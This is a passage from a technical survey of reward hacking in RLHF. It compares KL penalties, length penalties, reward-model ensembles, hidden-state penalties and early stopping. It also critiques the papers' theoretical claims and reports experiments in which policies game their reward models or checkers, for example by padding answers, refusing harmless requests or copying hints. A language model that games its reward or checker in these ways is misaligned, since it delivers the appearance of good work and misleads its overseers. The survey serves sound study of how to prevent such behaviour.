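Pressure to be brief can also create new hacks. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that predicts what shoppers will search for, points out that a response may be short because the shopper's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular search without using the input. The report also rejects an exact target length, since a model can reach it by repeating itself.

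It is less clear how much hacking remains in an ordinary chat model once its length is controlled. On Stack, more than half of the reward gain was unrelated to length, but the analysis can't separate real improvement from exploitation of other flaws in the reward model.

### Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds

Using an ensemble doesn't require guessing what the error is, provided that its members don't all make it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and most of the proxies 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer.

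Human raters often disagree, so Coste and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the gold model's labels in half of their experiments. They combined the reward models' scores using the mean, minimum and variance rules that Hahami and colleagues later expressed in one formula.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 percent when labels were clean and about 75 percent when they were noisy. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization. The mean rule overoptimized with noisy labels, because one member's very high score can still raise a response's average enough to rank it first.

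Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, and combining the ensemble with a KL penalty worked better than using either alone. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to stop overoptimization, and the final gold score was much lower.

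With noisy labels, the variance of the reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on their mean, but by only about 20 percent under the variance rule. Under that rule, the policy had mostly stopped exploiting disagreement among the models, so the overoptimization that remained without a KL penalty probably came from errors the models shared.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

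If an ensemble's members share errors because they come from one pretrained model, varying the pretraining should help. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

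The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on the first two tasks. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, even about responses that models with different pretraining scored poorly.

Training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so the minimum score in an ensemble might only reflect which model has the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that keeps the scores for each pair centred on zero. They still found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, although the differences were usually small.

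In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the policy beat the starting model 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble fine-tuned with different seeds, and 90 percent with an ensemble pretrained with different seeds. Under PPO, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles pretrained with different seeds, where it appeared only with the smallest reward models. No ensemble helped much on factual news summaries, however.

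### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for hacks that survived even in the more diverse ensembles, and found five.

| Task | Change after reinforcement learning on the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from 8% in the training data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Longest sequence copied from the post doubled |
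| Factual news summaries | Length fell |
| Factual news summaries | Fewer summaries included specific numbers |

In each case the individual reward models favoured the same change. For Reddit summaries, human raters only slightly preferred length and copying, but training greatly exaggerated both. A length penalty might correct the added length, which is a reason to combine it with an ensemble. For factual news summaries, however, the same penalty would make the problem worse, because the policy had already learned to write short, vague summaries, which contain few mistakes.

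*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra members. If each of J reward models has an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J].

An ensemble of J models is then equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models never raises this number above two. In tests with real reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

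The paper also proves that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every member overrates a response by the same amount h, the scores are the same as if the response were better by h and every member were right. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule can therefore correct the error, and a developer needs an outside measure of quality to notice it.

The choice of outside measure also affects how good the ensemble looks. If the measure is a single stronger model with random errors of its own, those errors look like errors that all the members share, so the ensemble seems worse than it is. If the stronger model shares the members' biases, the ensemble seems better than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the second problem. Their main evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and a separate judge, PaLM 2, detected more overoptimization than that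 evaluator did.

One experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* avoids both problems by using math questions with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and five reward models scored them. Choosing answers by the mean of all five scores found a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than using one reward model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. No pessimistic rule did significantly better than the mean. The mean chose a correct answer for 10 percent of the questions, although about 37 percent had a correct answer among the 32.

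### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

Testing whether a second regularizer adds protection requires comparing true reward with and without it at the same distance from the reference model. Comparing at the same KL coefficient β can be misleading, because adding a regularizer also changes how far the policy moves.

In the four-response example, adding the length penalty at β = 0.50 lowered the true reward from −0.100 to −0.130. But it also increased the KL divergence from 2.40 to 3.02, because the policy gave the rare exploit D more probability. Raising β to 0.53 brings the divergence back to 2.40 and the true reward to 0.025. So the length penalty helps at equal KL divergence, even though it lowered the true reward at equal β. At a divergence of 0.238, the true reward is 0.404 with the KL penalty alone, 0.487 with the length penalty added, 0.461 with the ensemble added, and 0.634 with both.

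Eisenstein and colleagues tested this for ensembles by training a policy roughly to convergence at each of several KL weights and plotting the evaluator's reward against the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries and the assistant task, ensembles whose members had different pretraining consistently gave a higher reward at a given divergence than single reward models or ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The results were in the same direction when PaLM 2 was the judge.

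Coste and colleagues also plotted gold score against KL divergence, using the same KL weight of 0.01 for the ensembles and the single reward models in the runs with clean labels. The ensembles did better in this comparison too. This evidence is less reliable because they measured both quantities during training, when a policy that has not converged may have a lower reward than is achievable at its KL divergence. They also estimated the divergence as half the average squared log ratio, which is accurate only for small log ratios. Their best-of-n results avoid these problems because the divergence depends almost entirely on n, but they can't show whether ensembles add protection to a KL penalty, since best-of-n doesn't use one.

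The length experiments don't include this comparison. Singhal and colleagues compare win rates between finished policies, *ODIN* compares scores at equal length, and Li and colleagues report scores alongside token counts. Two policies that write equally long answers can be at very different distances from the starting model, so part of the gain in *ODIN* could come from a policy that had moved further. The *ODIN* runs already vary both the KL weight and the length penalty, so plotting their scores against KL divergence instead of length would largely settle the question.

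## Is a penalty on hidden states an entropy bonus in another form?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups of researchers, penalize hidden states. One uses the policy's hidden states and describes its penalty as a kind of entropy regularization, while the other uses the reward model's and describes its penalty as a kind of pessimism. If both descriptions are right, both penalties are forms of regularization that already existed.

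### The energy-loss penalty

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, its input hidden state, into another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state h as its L1 norm, ‖h‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is the drop in this norm from input to output:

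ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁.

If the input is (3, −1, 2) and the output is (1, −2, 1), the energy falls from 6 to 4, so the loss is 2. The loss for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

The experiments used PPO and a learned reward to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek). The energy loss in the final layer rose gradually in all four, mostly because the norm of the output shrank. GPT-4 labeled a response as a hack if it strayed from the question, refused a harmless request or kept repeating itself. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels on 97.5 percent of 200 responses. Hacks tended to have a larger energy loss than the same policy's other responses.

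The penalty keeps the energy loss near its original value. The policy trains on

r(x, y) − λ · |ΔE₀(x) − ΔE(x)|,

where ΔE(x) is the policy's final-layer energy loss as it responds to prompt x. ΔE₀(x) is the starting model's loss for the same prompt, which the trainer computes once and stores.

PPO treats the reward of a sampled response as a fixed number. The penalty therefore makes responses with a large change in energy less likely, but PPO doesn't directly adjust the weights to reduce the change in energy for a given text. Because the weights still change for other reasons, the same text can have a different penalty later in training, so this isn't a response-level penalty.

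### The claimed link to entropy

Miao and colleagues write that their method can be "conceptually interpreted as an entropy-regularized RL algorithm". They base this on a corollary,

H(Y) ≤ [average of (ΔE + a)²] / (2s²) + log √(2πs²),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the model's output and s is any positive constant. The offset a is the average norm of the layer's outputs minus the average norm of its inputs. While ΔE is below −a, a rise in energy loss makes the squared term smaller and lowers the bound. They conclude that preventing the rise also prevents entropy from falling too far. Above that threshold the relation reverses, as they acknowledge.

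Even if the corollary is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow. An upper bound limits how high entropy can be, whereas an entropy bonus is supposed to keep it from getting too low. In the four-response example, no policy can have an entropy above log 4, about 1.39. The reference model's entropy is 0.89, and a policy that always writes the exploit D has an entropy of zero. Both satisfy the bound, and raising it would not raise the entropy of either.

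The two methods can also have different optimal policies. Suppose several responses to a prompt have equal proxy rewards and the same energy loss as the starting model. An entropy bonus is largest when the policy gives them all equally often. The energy-loss penalty is zero however the policy divides its probability among them, even if it always gives the same one.

The threshold causes another problem. By definition, −a is the average energy loss, so the average of (ΔE + a)² is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the loss by the same amount on every prompt, the bound would not change. If a were instead fixed at its value for the starting model, training would begin at the threshold, and a rise in the average loss with no change in variance would raise the bound. The argument works only if such a rise lowers the bound.

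The proof of the corollary also assumes that the prompt completely determines the response. An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty about the response to a given prompt, and this assumption sets that uncertainty to zero. The remaining H(Y) measures only how much responses vary across prompts. The assumption is also false in the experiments, since the policy sampled its responses at random.

The theorem behind the corollary contains an error. It uses the same formula to bound the mutual information between prompt and response, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt. If the layer lowers the norm by the same amount for every prompt, the first term is zero, and with s = 0.1 the bound is −1.4. Mutual information can't be negative, so the theorem can't hold as stated.

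It isn't even clear that less energy should mean less entropy. If a network multiplied its final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token, halving the hidden state would halve the scores and make the token probabilities more even. A larger energy loss would then go with higher entropy. (Models like Llama rescale the hidden state first, which removes this effect.)

Miao and colleagues measured how much easier a response is to predict when the model has seen the prompt, and found that this difference shrank when energy loss was very high. That supports using energy loss as a warning that responses are becoming generic. It doesn't test the entropy interpretation, which would require tracking the policy's entropy with and without the penalty.

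Experiments with entropy bonuses also count against this interpretation. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, an entropy bonus did worse than a KL penalty. If the energy-loss penalty worked by preserving entropy, we might expect it to do worse too, but it seems to have done better. This isn't decisive, because the models and tasks differed. But unlike an entropy bonus, the energy-loss penalty compares the policy with the starting model on every prompt, so it looks more like a crude measure of the distance between them, based on one number per response.

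### Results against other restraints

Miao and colleagues tested the method on conversation and on summarizing Reddit posts. For conversation, they trained the reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, which cover ordinary requests for help and prompts that invite harmful answers. They also tested the policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions they did not use in training. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders to reduce the effect of position. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama 3 8B with the energy-loss penalty.

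| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72, 19, 9 | 69, 20, 11 | 62, 24, 14 | 81, 10, 9 |
| PPO without a penalty | 76, 17, 7 | 78, 12, 10 | 68, 20, 12 | 66, 21, 13 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 59, 30, 11 | 46, 33, 21 | 51, 29, 20 | 57, 25, 18 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69, 22, 9 | 52, 30, 18 | 58, 26, 16 | 46, 32, 22 |
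| Ensemble, mean | 64, 27, 9 | 66, 23, 11 | 57, 27, 16 | 52, 28, 20 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48, 37, 15 | 63, 24, 13 | 45, 32, 23 | 56, 26, 18 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 59, 31, 10 | 64, 24, 12 | 49, 30, 21 | 40, 36, 24 |

The method won more often than it lost against every opponent. On the three conversation sets, it beat plain PPO by more than it beat the starting model, which suggests that plain PPO had made the model worse. Win rates during training fit this, since plain PPO improved at first and then declined sharply. The length penalty reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, partly because it doesn't address needless refusals. The KL penalty prevented the decline, but the policy improved less than with the energy-loss penalty.

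The advantage over the KL penalty was smaller with some of the other models. Mistral 7B won 36 percent of comparisons on the harmlessness prompts and lost 34 percent.

The penalty also helped with better reward models. With *ODIN*'s length-corrected reward model, adding the penalty won 67 percent of comparisons and lost 8 percent on the helpfulness prompts, and 52 and 18 percent on the harmlessness prompts. With *InfoRM* (2024), a reward model from the same group that discards some of the information about a response before scoring it, wins and losses were 46 and 17 percent on helpfulness and 60 and 15 percent on harmlessness. So the penalty seems to correct something that these reward models miss.

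The results don't seem to depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. The energy-loss penalty also came out ahead on AlpacaFarm and the summaries when the judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a pair of human annotators. The annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, rated it better than the KL penalty in 49 percent of the AlpacaFarm comparisons and worse in 19 percent.

The KL penalty looks reasonably well tuned. The experimenters tried five weights between 0.0001 and 0.5, and the best were in the middle of the range, at 0.01 for AlpacaFarm and 0.1 for summaries. But these weights were mostly a factor of ten apart, whereas the experimenters chose the weight of their own penalty from eight evenly spaced values. The length penalty had a single setting for each task. The ensembles apparently ran without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles need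 a small one to stop overoptimization under PPO.

None of the baselines used an entropy bonus, so the experiments don't test the claim about entropy. They also compare finished policies rather than true reward at equal KL divergence, so the energy-loss penalty might help only by letting the policy move a more useful distance from where it started.

Nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication of the energy loss finding. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents energy loss as a signal for monitoring training, but it repeats the original finding without testing it. Even the group's own next paper on the subject includes only one competing regularizer, a KL penalty.

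### A penalty in the reward model's latent space

That next paper is *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), and its penalty uses the hidden states of InfoRM. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a large hidden state. InfoRM first compresses that state into a vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, adds some random noise, and computes the score from s alone. This is an information bottleneck. Training maximizes

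log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)) − b · [KL(p(s given y₁) ‖ N) + KL(p(s given y₀) ‖ N)],

where people preferred y₁ to y₀, N is a standard normal distribution and b is a weight. The first term is the usual reward-model objective. The second makes it costly for s to carry information about a response, so the network should keep mainly what helps it to predict preferences.

To measure how unusual a response is, they use the Mahalanobis distance

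D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the starting model's responses. This distance takes into account how much those responses vary in each direction. Suppose that s has two independent entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A shift of 1 in the first entry then gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 10.

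Across four models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks were much further away than the policy's other responses. Ordinary Euclidean distance didn't separate the two groups. In the hidden states of a reward model without the bottleneck, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacks, a limit that *InfoRM* had already reported. The method therefore depends on having a reward model with the bottleneck.

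The penalty subtracts γ · D(s) from the reward, where γ is its weight. Since the reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, this is a response-level penalty, and combining it with a KL penalty would be equivalent to changing the reference model. The formula scores each response separately, although the paper describes the penalty as working at the level of distributions. A policy that always gave the same typical response would have a small penalty, whereas an entropy bonus or a KL penalty would discourage such a policy. This method therefore isn't an entropy bonus either.

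The table gives win and loss percentages, as judged by GPT-4, for policies trained with InfoRM and the latent-space penalty. All the opponents also used InfoRM, so only the penalty differs.

| Policy | Against no penalty, helpfulness | Against no penalty, harmlessness | Against KL penalty, helpfulness | Against KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2, 24.2 | 39.2, 16.3 | 57.0, 13.0 | 30.0, 24.2 |
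| Llama 3 8B | 25.8, 20.8 | 43.6, 17.9 | 62.4, 16.8 | 32.0, 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5, 19.4 | 42.0, 20.3 | 50.7, 15.9 | 33.3, 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5, 28.1 | 34.8, 19.6 | 51.2, 17.0 | 31.6, 27.5 |

On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM already prevented most hacking, the latent-space penalty added little but did far better than the KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it was clearly better than no penalty but only slightly better than the KL penalty. The KL weights tried went as low as 0.0001, which should restrain the policy very little, so a weaker KL penalty would probably have closed much of the gap on helpfulness but allowed more hacking on harmlessness prompts. The latent-space penalty seems to avoid that tradeoff because it barely penalizes typical responses.

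The penalty helped less when training used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which makes hacking rarer. On harmlessness prompts, the policy then won 28.5 percent of comparisons with InfoRM alone and lost 19.8 percent. We would expect this smaller benefit if the penalty works by preventing hacks.

The same distance can also be used to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues counted a response as an outlier if it was so far from the starting model's responses that fewer than 1 percent of normal responses should be that far away. They trained Llama 2 7B on an ordinary reward model and used the share of outliers to decide when to stop. The resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty, so the distance can help even when it isn't used to change the reward.

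### The claimed equivalence to pessimism

Miao and colleagues also claim that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism. Suppose the reward is linear in s, so that r = θᵀs for some list of weights θ. Training on a limited number of comparisons gives an estimate θ̂, and the true weights lie somewhere in a region around it. If the region has radius ρ, measured with the covariance Σ, the lowest reward that any θ in it gives to a response is

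θ̂ᵀs − ρ · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

This is the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from zero. It is in effect the minimum rule for an ensemble of every linear reward model in the region.

This derivation is much closer to the actual method than the one for energy loss, but it doesn't establish an equivalence. In the pessimistic objective it starts from, a single adversary chooses one θ for the whole policy. The derivation then allows a different θ for each response, which can only lower the result. Suppose half of a policy's responses are three standard deviations from zero in one direction and half are three in the opposite direction. Any change in θ that lowers the reward of one half raises that of the other by the same amount, so a single adversary can't lower the average. The penalty, however, subtracts 3ρ from the reward of every response. The method therefore optimizes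 a lower bound on the pessimistic objective, and that bound can be much more cautious than the objective itself.

They also measure distance from μ in the method but from zero in the proof, and add μ only at the end. This gap seems fixable by measuring every reward relative to the starting model's average response, much as Liu and colleagues use a baseline policy. The distance from μ then follows directly.

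Two other assumptions fit the experiments less well. The proof assumes the score is linear in s, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network, which need not be linear. The proof also assumes the starting model wrote the responses in the preference data. In the experiments, those responses came from Anthropic's dataset, while the starting models had learned from a separate collection of ChatGPT conversations. If the two kinds of responses vary in different directions, Σ doesn't correctly describe where the reward model is uncertain.

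As with Liu and colleagues' method, the argument covers only errors that more comparisons would remove, and more comparisons wouldn't remove the raters' liking for padding. In practice, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and the penalty shortened them further. The penalty may shorten responses because very long ones are unusual for the starting model, a reason unrelated to uncertainty about θ.

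### Changing the reward model's own hidden states

Both penalties leave the reward model unchanged during reinforcement learning and subtract a term from its score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) instead regularizes the reward model's hidden states while that model is being trained. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues, identifies widely varying norms of these hidden states as the main reason the reward model generalizes badly to new inputs. Energy loss also concerns norms, but in a different network. Regularizing the reward model's hidden states produces a different proxy reward, which reinforcement learning can still overoptimize. The bottleneck in InfoRM is also applied while training the reward model, although the penalty built on it is applied during reinforcement learning.

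*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) combines the two networks by giving the policy's hidden states to the reward model as an extra input. The reward for a given prompt and response can then change as the policy changes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the extra input lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error. As with the bound on entropy, this doesn't determine the actual error, which could stay the same or even grow while remaining below the new bound.

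## Which failures the regularizers share

The six regularizers depend on different things, such as probabilities, token counts, scores and activations, but none depends on whether a response is correct. A fourth view holds that this is what they have most in common. They should all fail when a reward hack and a good response look alike in everything the trainer records.

### Swapping correct answers and hacks

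Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for rule-based checks. Their checker gives a reward of 1 to the responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which are the hacks.

Suppose the checker accepts two answers, P and Q, to a prompt. Either P is correct and Q is a hack, or the reverse. The checker, the starting model and the training algorithm are the same in both cases. If we run training once for each case with the same random choices, the two runs therefore produce the same responses, rewards, gradients and policies at every step.

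Any rule that corrects the training updates using only this record makes the same corrections in both runs. To succeed, it has to make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. This means making Q rarer but not P if P is correct, and the reverse if Q is correct, and no update can do both. The general proof swaps the labels of all accepted responses at once. A longer record doesn't help, because the additional entries are also the same in both runs. Randomness in the rule doesn't help either.

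The same kind of comparison gives two related results. A monitor that uses only the training record raises an alarm just as often when every accepted response is correct as when some are hacks. Even if the developer knows that hacks exist, any method of identifying them from the record will misclassify a given accepted response at least half the time under some possible labelling.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for agents whose observed reward may be wrong. In one of its examples, a robot observes a high reward while standing in the shower. The error might be in that reward or in the reward for something else, such as baking cakes, so the robot doesn't know which to do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the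 expected true reward. It shows that when every possible policy is allowed, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. A regularizer can help by excluding some policies, but which ones it should exclude depends on where the proxy is wrong.

### The argument applied to three penalties

Moya and colleagues first show that a KL penalty keeps the KL divergence at or below (1 − p₀)/β if training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient. Here p₀ is the share of responses that the checker accepts at the start. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of hacks to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.02, hacks can become at most 10 percentage points more common. But the inequality holds for any set of responses, so correct answers can't become more than 10 points more common either. With β = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.7, the limit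 on the divergence is 6, which is too large for the inequality to limit hacks at all.

Gradient regularization uses only the average reward and its derivatives, which stay the same when we swap which responses are labelled hacks and which are labelled correct. Moya and colleagues tested it on a small simulated problem with eight prompts, where they could compute every probability exactly. They graded each run under two opposite labellings and counted an update as a success if it made hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. With no regularization, every update succeeded under the first labelling and none under the second. With the strongest regularization, none succeeded under the first and fewer than a quarter succeeded under the second. No update succeeded under both, so tuning the penalty only changed which labelling benefited. This result doesn't refute the theory of Ackermann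 and colleagues, which excludes some labellings by assuming that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses.

Another penalty keeps the relative probability of two accepted responses close to its value under the reference model. It simplifies a method from preference training. That method uses pairs constructed to be equally good, whereas two responses accepted by the same checker may not be.

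Moya and colleagues show how this can backfire, using a prompt with only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong. The checker accepts both, so the reward is always 1 and only the penalty moves the policy. Suppose the reference model gives the correct response half the time and the current policy gives it 90 percent of the time, perhaps because the developer has fine-tuned the model on good examples. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and the share of wrong responses rises from 10 percent toward 50. An ordinary KL penalty would have the same effect here. If training starts at the reference model instead, the policy doesn't move and half its responses stay wrong.

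The theorem places the same limit on penalties based on entropy, length or the policy's activations, because a trainer can compute these from the record. It also applies to early stopping based on the training reward. It is less clear whether it applies to ensembles, because their members learned from human comparisons, which contain information about quality.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

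The theorem assumes one fixed checker with a yes-or-no reward, and a starting policy that produces both correct answers and hacks. It also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response, but dropping this assumption only adds possibilities, so there is still no guarantee. The important assumption is that any accepted response might be correct or wrong.

In practice, developers know more than that. They know, for example, that a program that rewrites its own tests is not the right solution. Such knowledge can exclude one of the two labellings, and then the argument no longer applies. When a length penalty works, it relies on this kind of knowledge. The number of tokens is in the record, but developers penalize it because they believe that padding doesn't make a response better. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every labelling, but any of the restraints may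 still succeed on a particular task.

The theorem also sets a demanding goal, because it requires hacks to become rarer. Many developers would settle for more correct answers, which a KL penalty can guarantee in this setting. At the optimum, every accepted response is exp(1/β)/Z times as likely as under the reference model. No reward is above 1, so the normalizing sum Z can't exceed exp(1/β), and correct answers never become rarer. Hacks become more likely by the same factor. So if the checker accepts every correct answer and training reaches the exact optimum, overoptimization can't happen at any β. If correct answers do become rarer in this setting, training must have departed from that optimum. A graded reward doesn't give this guarantee, because a hack can score higher than a good answer and displace it, as D does in the four-response example.

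The guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. It is also compatible with the theorem, again because it concerns higher true reward, which is possible even while hacks become more common.

### Predictions for five kinds of error

At the optimum under a KL penalty, how likely the policy is to produce a hack rather than a good response depends on the odds of the two under the reference model, on β, and on the gap between their rewards after any response-level penalty. Protection against the hack therefore depends on how common it was before training and on whether the penalty differs between the two responses.

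If a hack is rare under the reference model, a KL penalty keeps it rare unless its advantage in proxy reward is large compared with β. An entropy bonus weakens this protection.

If a hack is common under the reference model, staying near that model gives little protection. A hack and a good answer with equal scores keep the same odds at every β. They also do so at every step of mirror descent, so stopping early doesn't help. Policy gradient behaves differently. Moya and colleagues give an example with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. The log odds of the hack against the correct answer change at a rate of

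(share rejected) · (probability of hack − probability of correct answer),

so whichever is more common pulls further ahead.

With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty can fail at any value of its coefficient β. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble only thins the tail. If five independent errors each exceed x with probability 1/x³, all five exceed it with probability 1/x¹⁵, which still falls more slowly than an exponential as x grows.

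An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If the error comes with a visible feature such as length, a penalty on that feature can correct it, but only if a response that exploits the error differs from a good response in that feature.

In the table, "proved" means that a theorem or identity gives the result under its assumptions, "measured" means that the result was found in an experiment with trained models, and "predicted" means that only the reasoning above supports it.

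| Restraint | Rare under the reference | Common under the reference | Heavy-tailed | Shared by all reward models | Tied to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits the hack (proved) | Keeps odds between equal scores (proved) | Can fail completely (proved) | Helps only if the hack is rare (predicted) | Uneven effect on length (measured) |
| Entropy bonus | Raises the hack's odds while it is less likely than good answers (proved) | Moves odds toward even (proved) | No protection (predicted) | No protection (predicted) | May favour long answers (predicted) |
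| Length penalty | No effect at equal length (proved) | No effect at equal length (proved) | No effect at equal length (proved) | No effect at equal length (proved) | Shortens answers, with mixed results for quality (measured) |
| Reward ensemble | Helps if members disagree (predicted) | Little help, since members probably agree (predicted) | Leaves the tail heavy (proved) | No effect (proved) | Length still doubled on one task (measured) |
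| Hidden-state penalty | Helps if activations are unusual (measured) | Little help (predicted) | Helps only if activations are unusual (predicted) | Helps only if activations are unusual (predicted) | Shortens answers (measured) |
| Early stopping | Limits the hack under mirror descent (proved) | Keeps odds between equal scores under mirror descent (proved) | Can fail (predicted) | Needs an outside score (predicted) | Needs an outside score (predicted) |

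Several regularizers protect against hacks that are rare in the reference model's outputs, so a second regularizer is most likely to be redundant against those hacks. None of them reliably corrects hacks that are already common. The predictions about ensembles are the least certain, because the experiments measured overall gains without separating rare hacks from common ones.

### A test with common hacks

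Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the prediction about common hacks on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer, the hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of its accepted answers were hacks, averaged over problems.

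One experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer that the checker accepted, while keeping the number of checker errors the same. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of hacks to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems shared one, the share ended at 16 percent on average, although the runs varied widely.

This happens because all the problems share the network's weights. Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to 6 × 7 but rejects it on the other 63 problems. Each rejection makes the model less likely to answer 37 on that problem, and part of that change carries over to 6 × 7. If the checker accepts 37 on every problem, no rejections make that answer less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing could carry over, this difference almost disappeared.

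A KL penalty prevented the useful part of this effect. When each problem had a different wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 kept the share of hacks exactly where it had been before training, as the formula for the KL-penalized optimum predicts, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Under the same formula, a policy that gave only accepted answers, in their original proportions, would be right about 87 percent of the time. So about 11 of the 16 lost points come from keeping the original share of hacks, and the rest come from rejected answers that the policy still gives because of the penalty.

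The KL penalty should help when training would otherwise increase the share of hacks. Tripling the learning rate did this, raising the share by 60 points when all the problems had the same wrong answer. But Li and colleagues tested the penalty only at the lower learning rate, so they didn't measure its effect where it should matter most. At still higher learning rates, even hacks that the checker accepted on only one problem became more common. These results also come from a tiny model, and the experimenters planted the hacks in its training data.

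Training reduced hacks using only the checker's feedback, but this is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Hacks decreased because the network treated a wrong answer similarly across problems and learned correct answers in a more problem-specific way. If the answer accepted on only one problem had been correct, the same training pressure could have made it less likely.

### Audits of accepted responses

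The most direct way around the theorem is to check some of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits according to a table of rules, but the checker graded only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was right in the last two digits and wrong in the earlier ones, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint.

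Their correction uses the audits to estimate the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the probability of hacks fastest. To avoid slowing learning, it removes the part of that direction that also raises the checker's reward. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to what remains. The table gives percentages of test responses, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
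|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 0 | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | 293 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with audits of about a quarter of them | 72 | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

None of these runs used a KL penalty, but we can estimate its effect. Before training, 44 percent of the accepted responses were correct. If that share was similar across prompts, the exact optimum under a KL penalty would have reached an accuracy of at most about 44 percent, far better than GRPO alone but far worse than GRPO with 72 audits.

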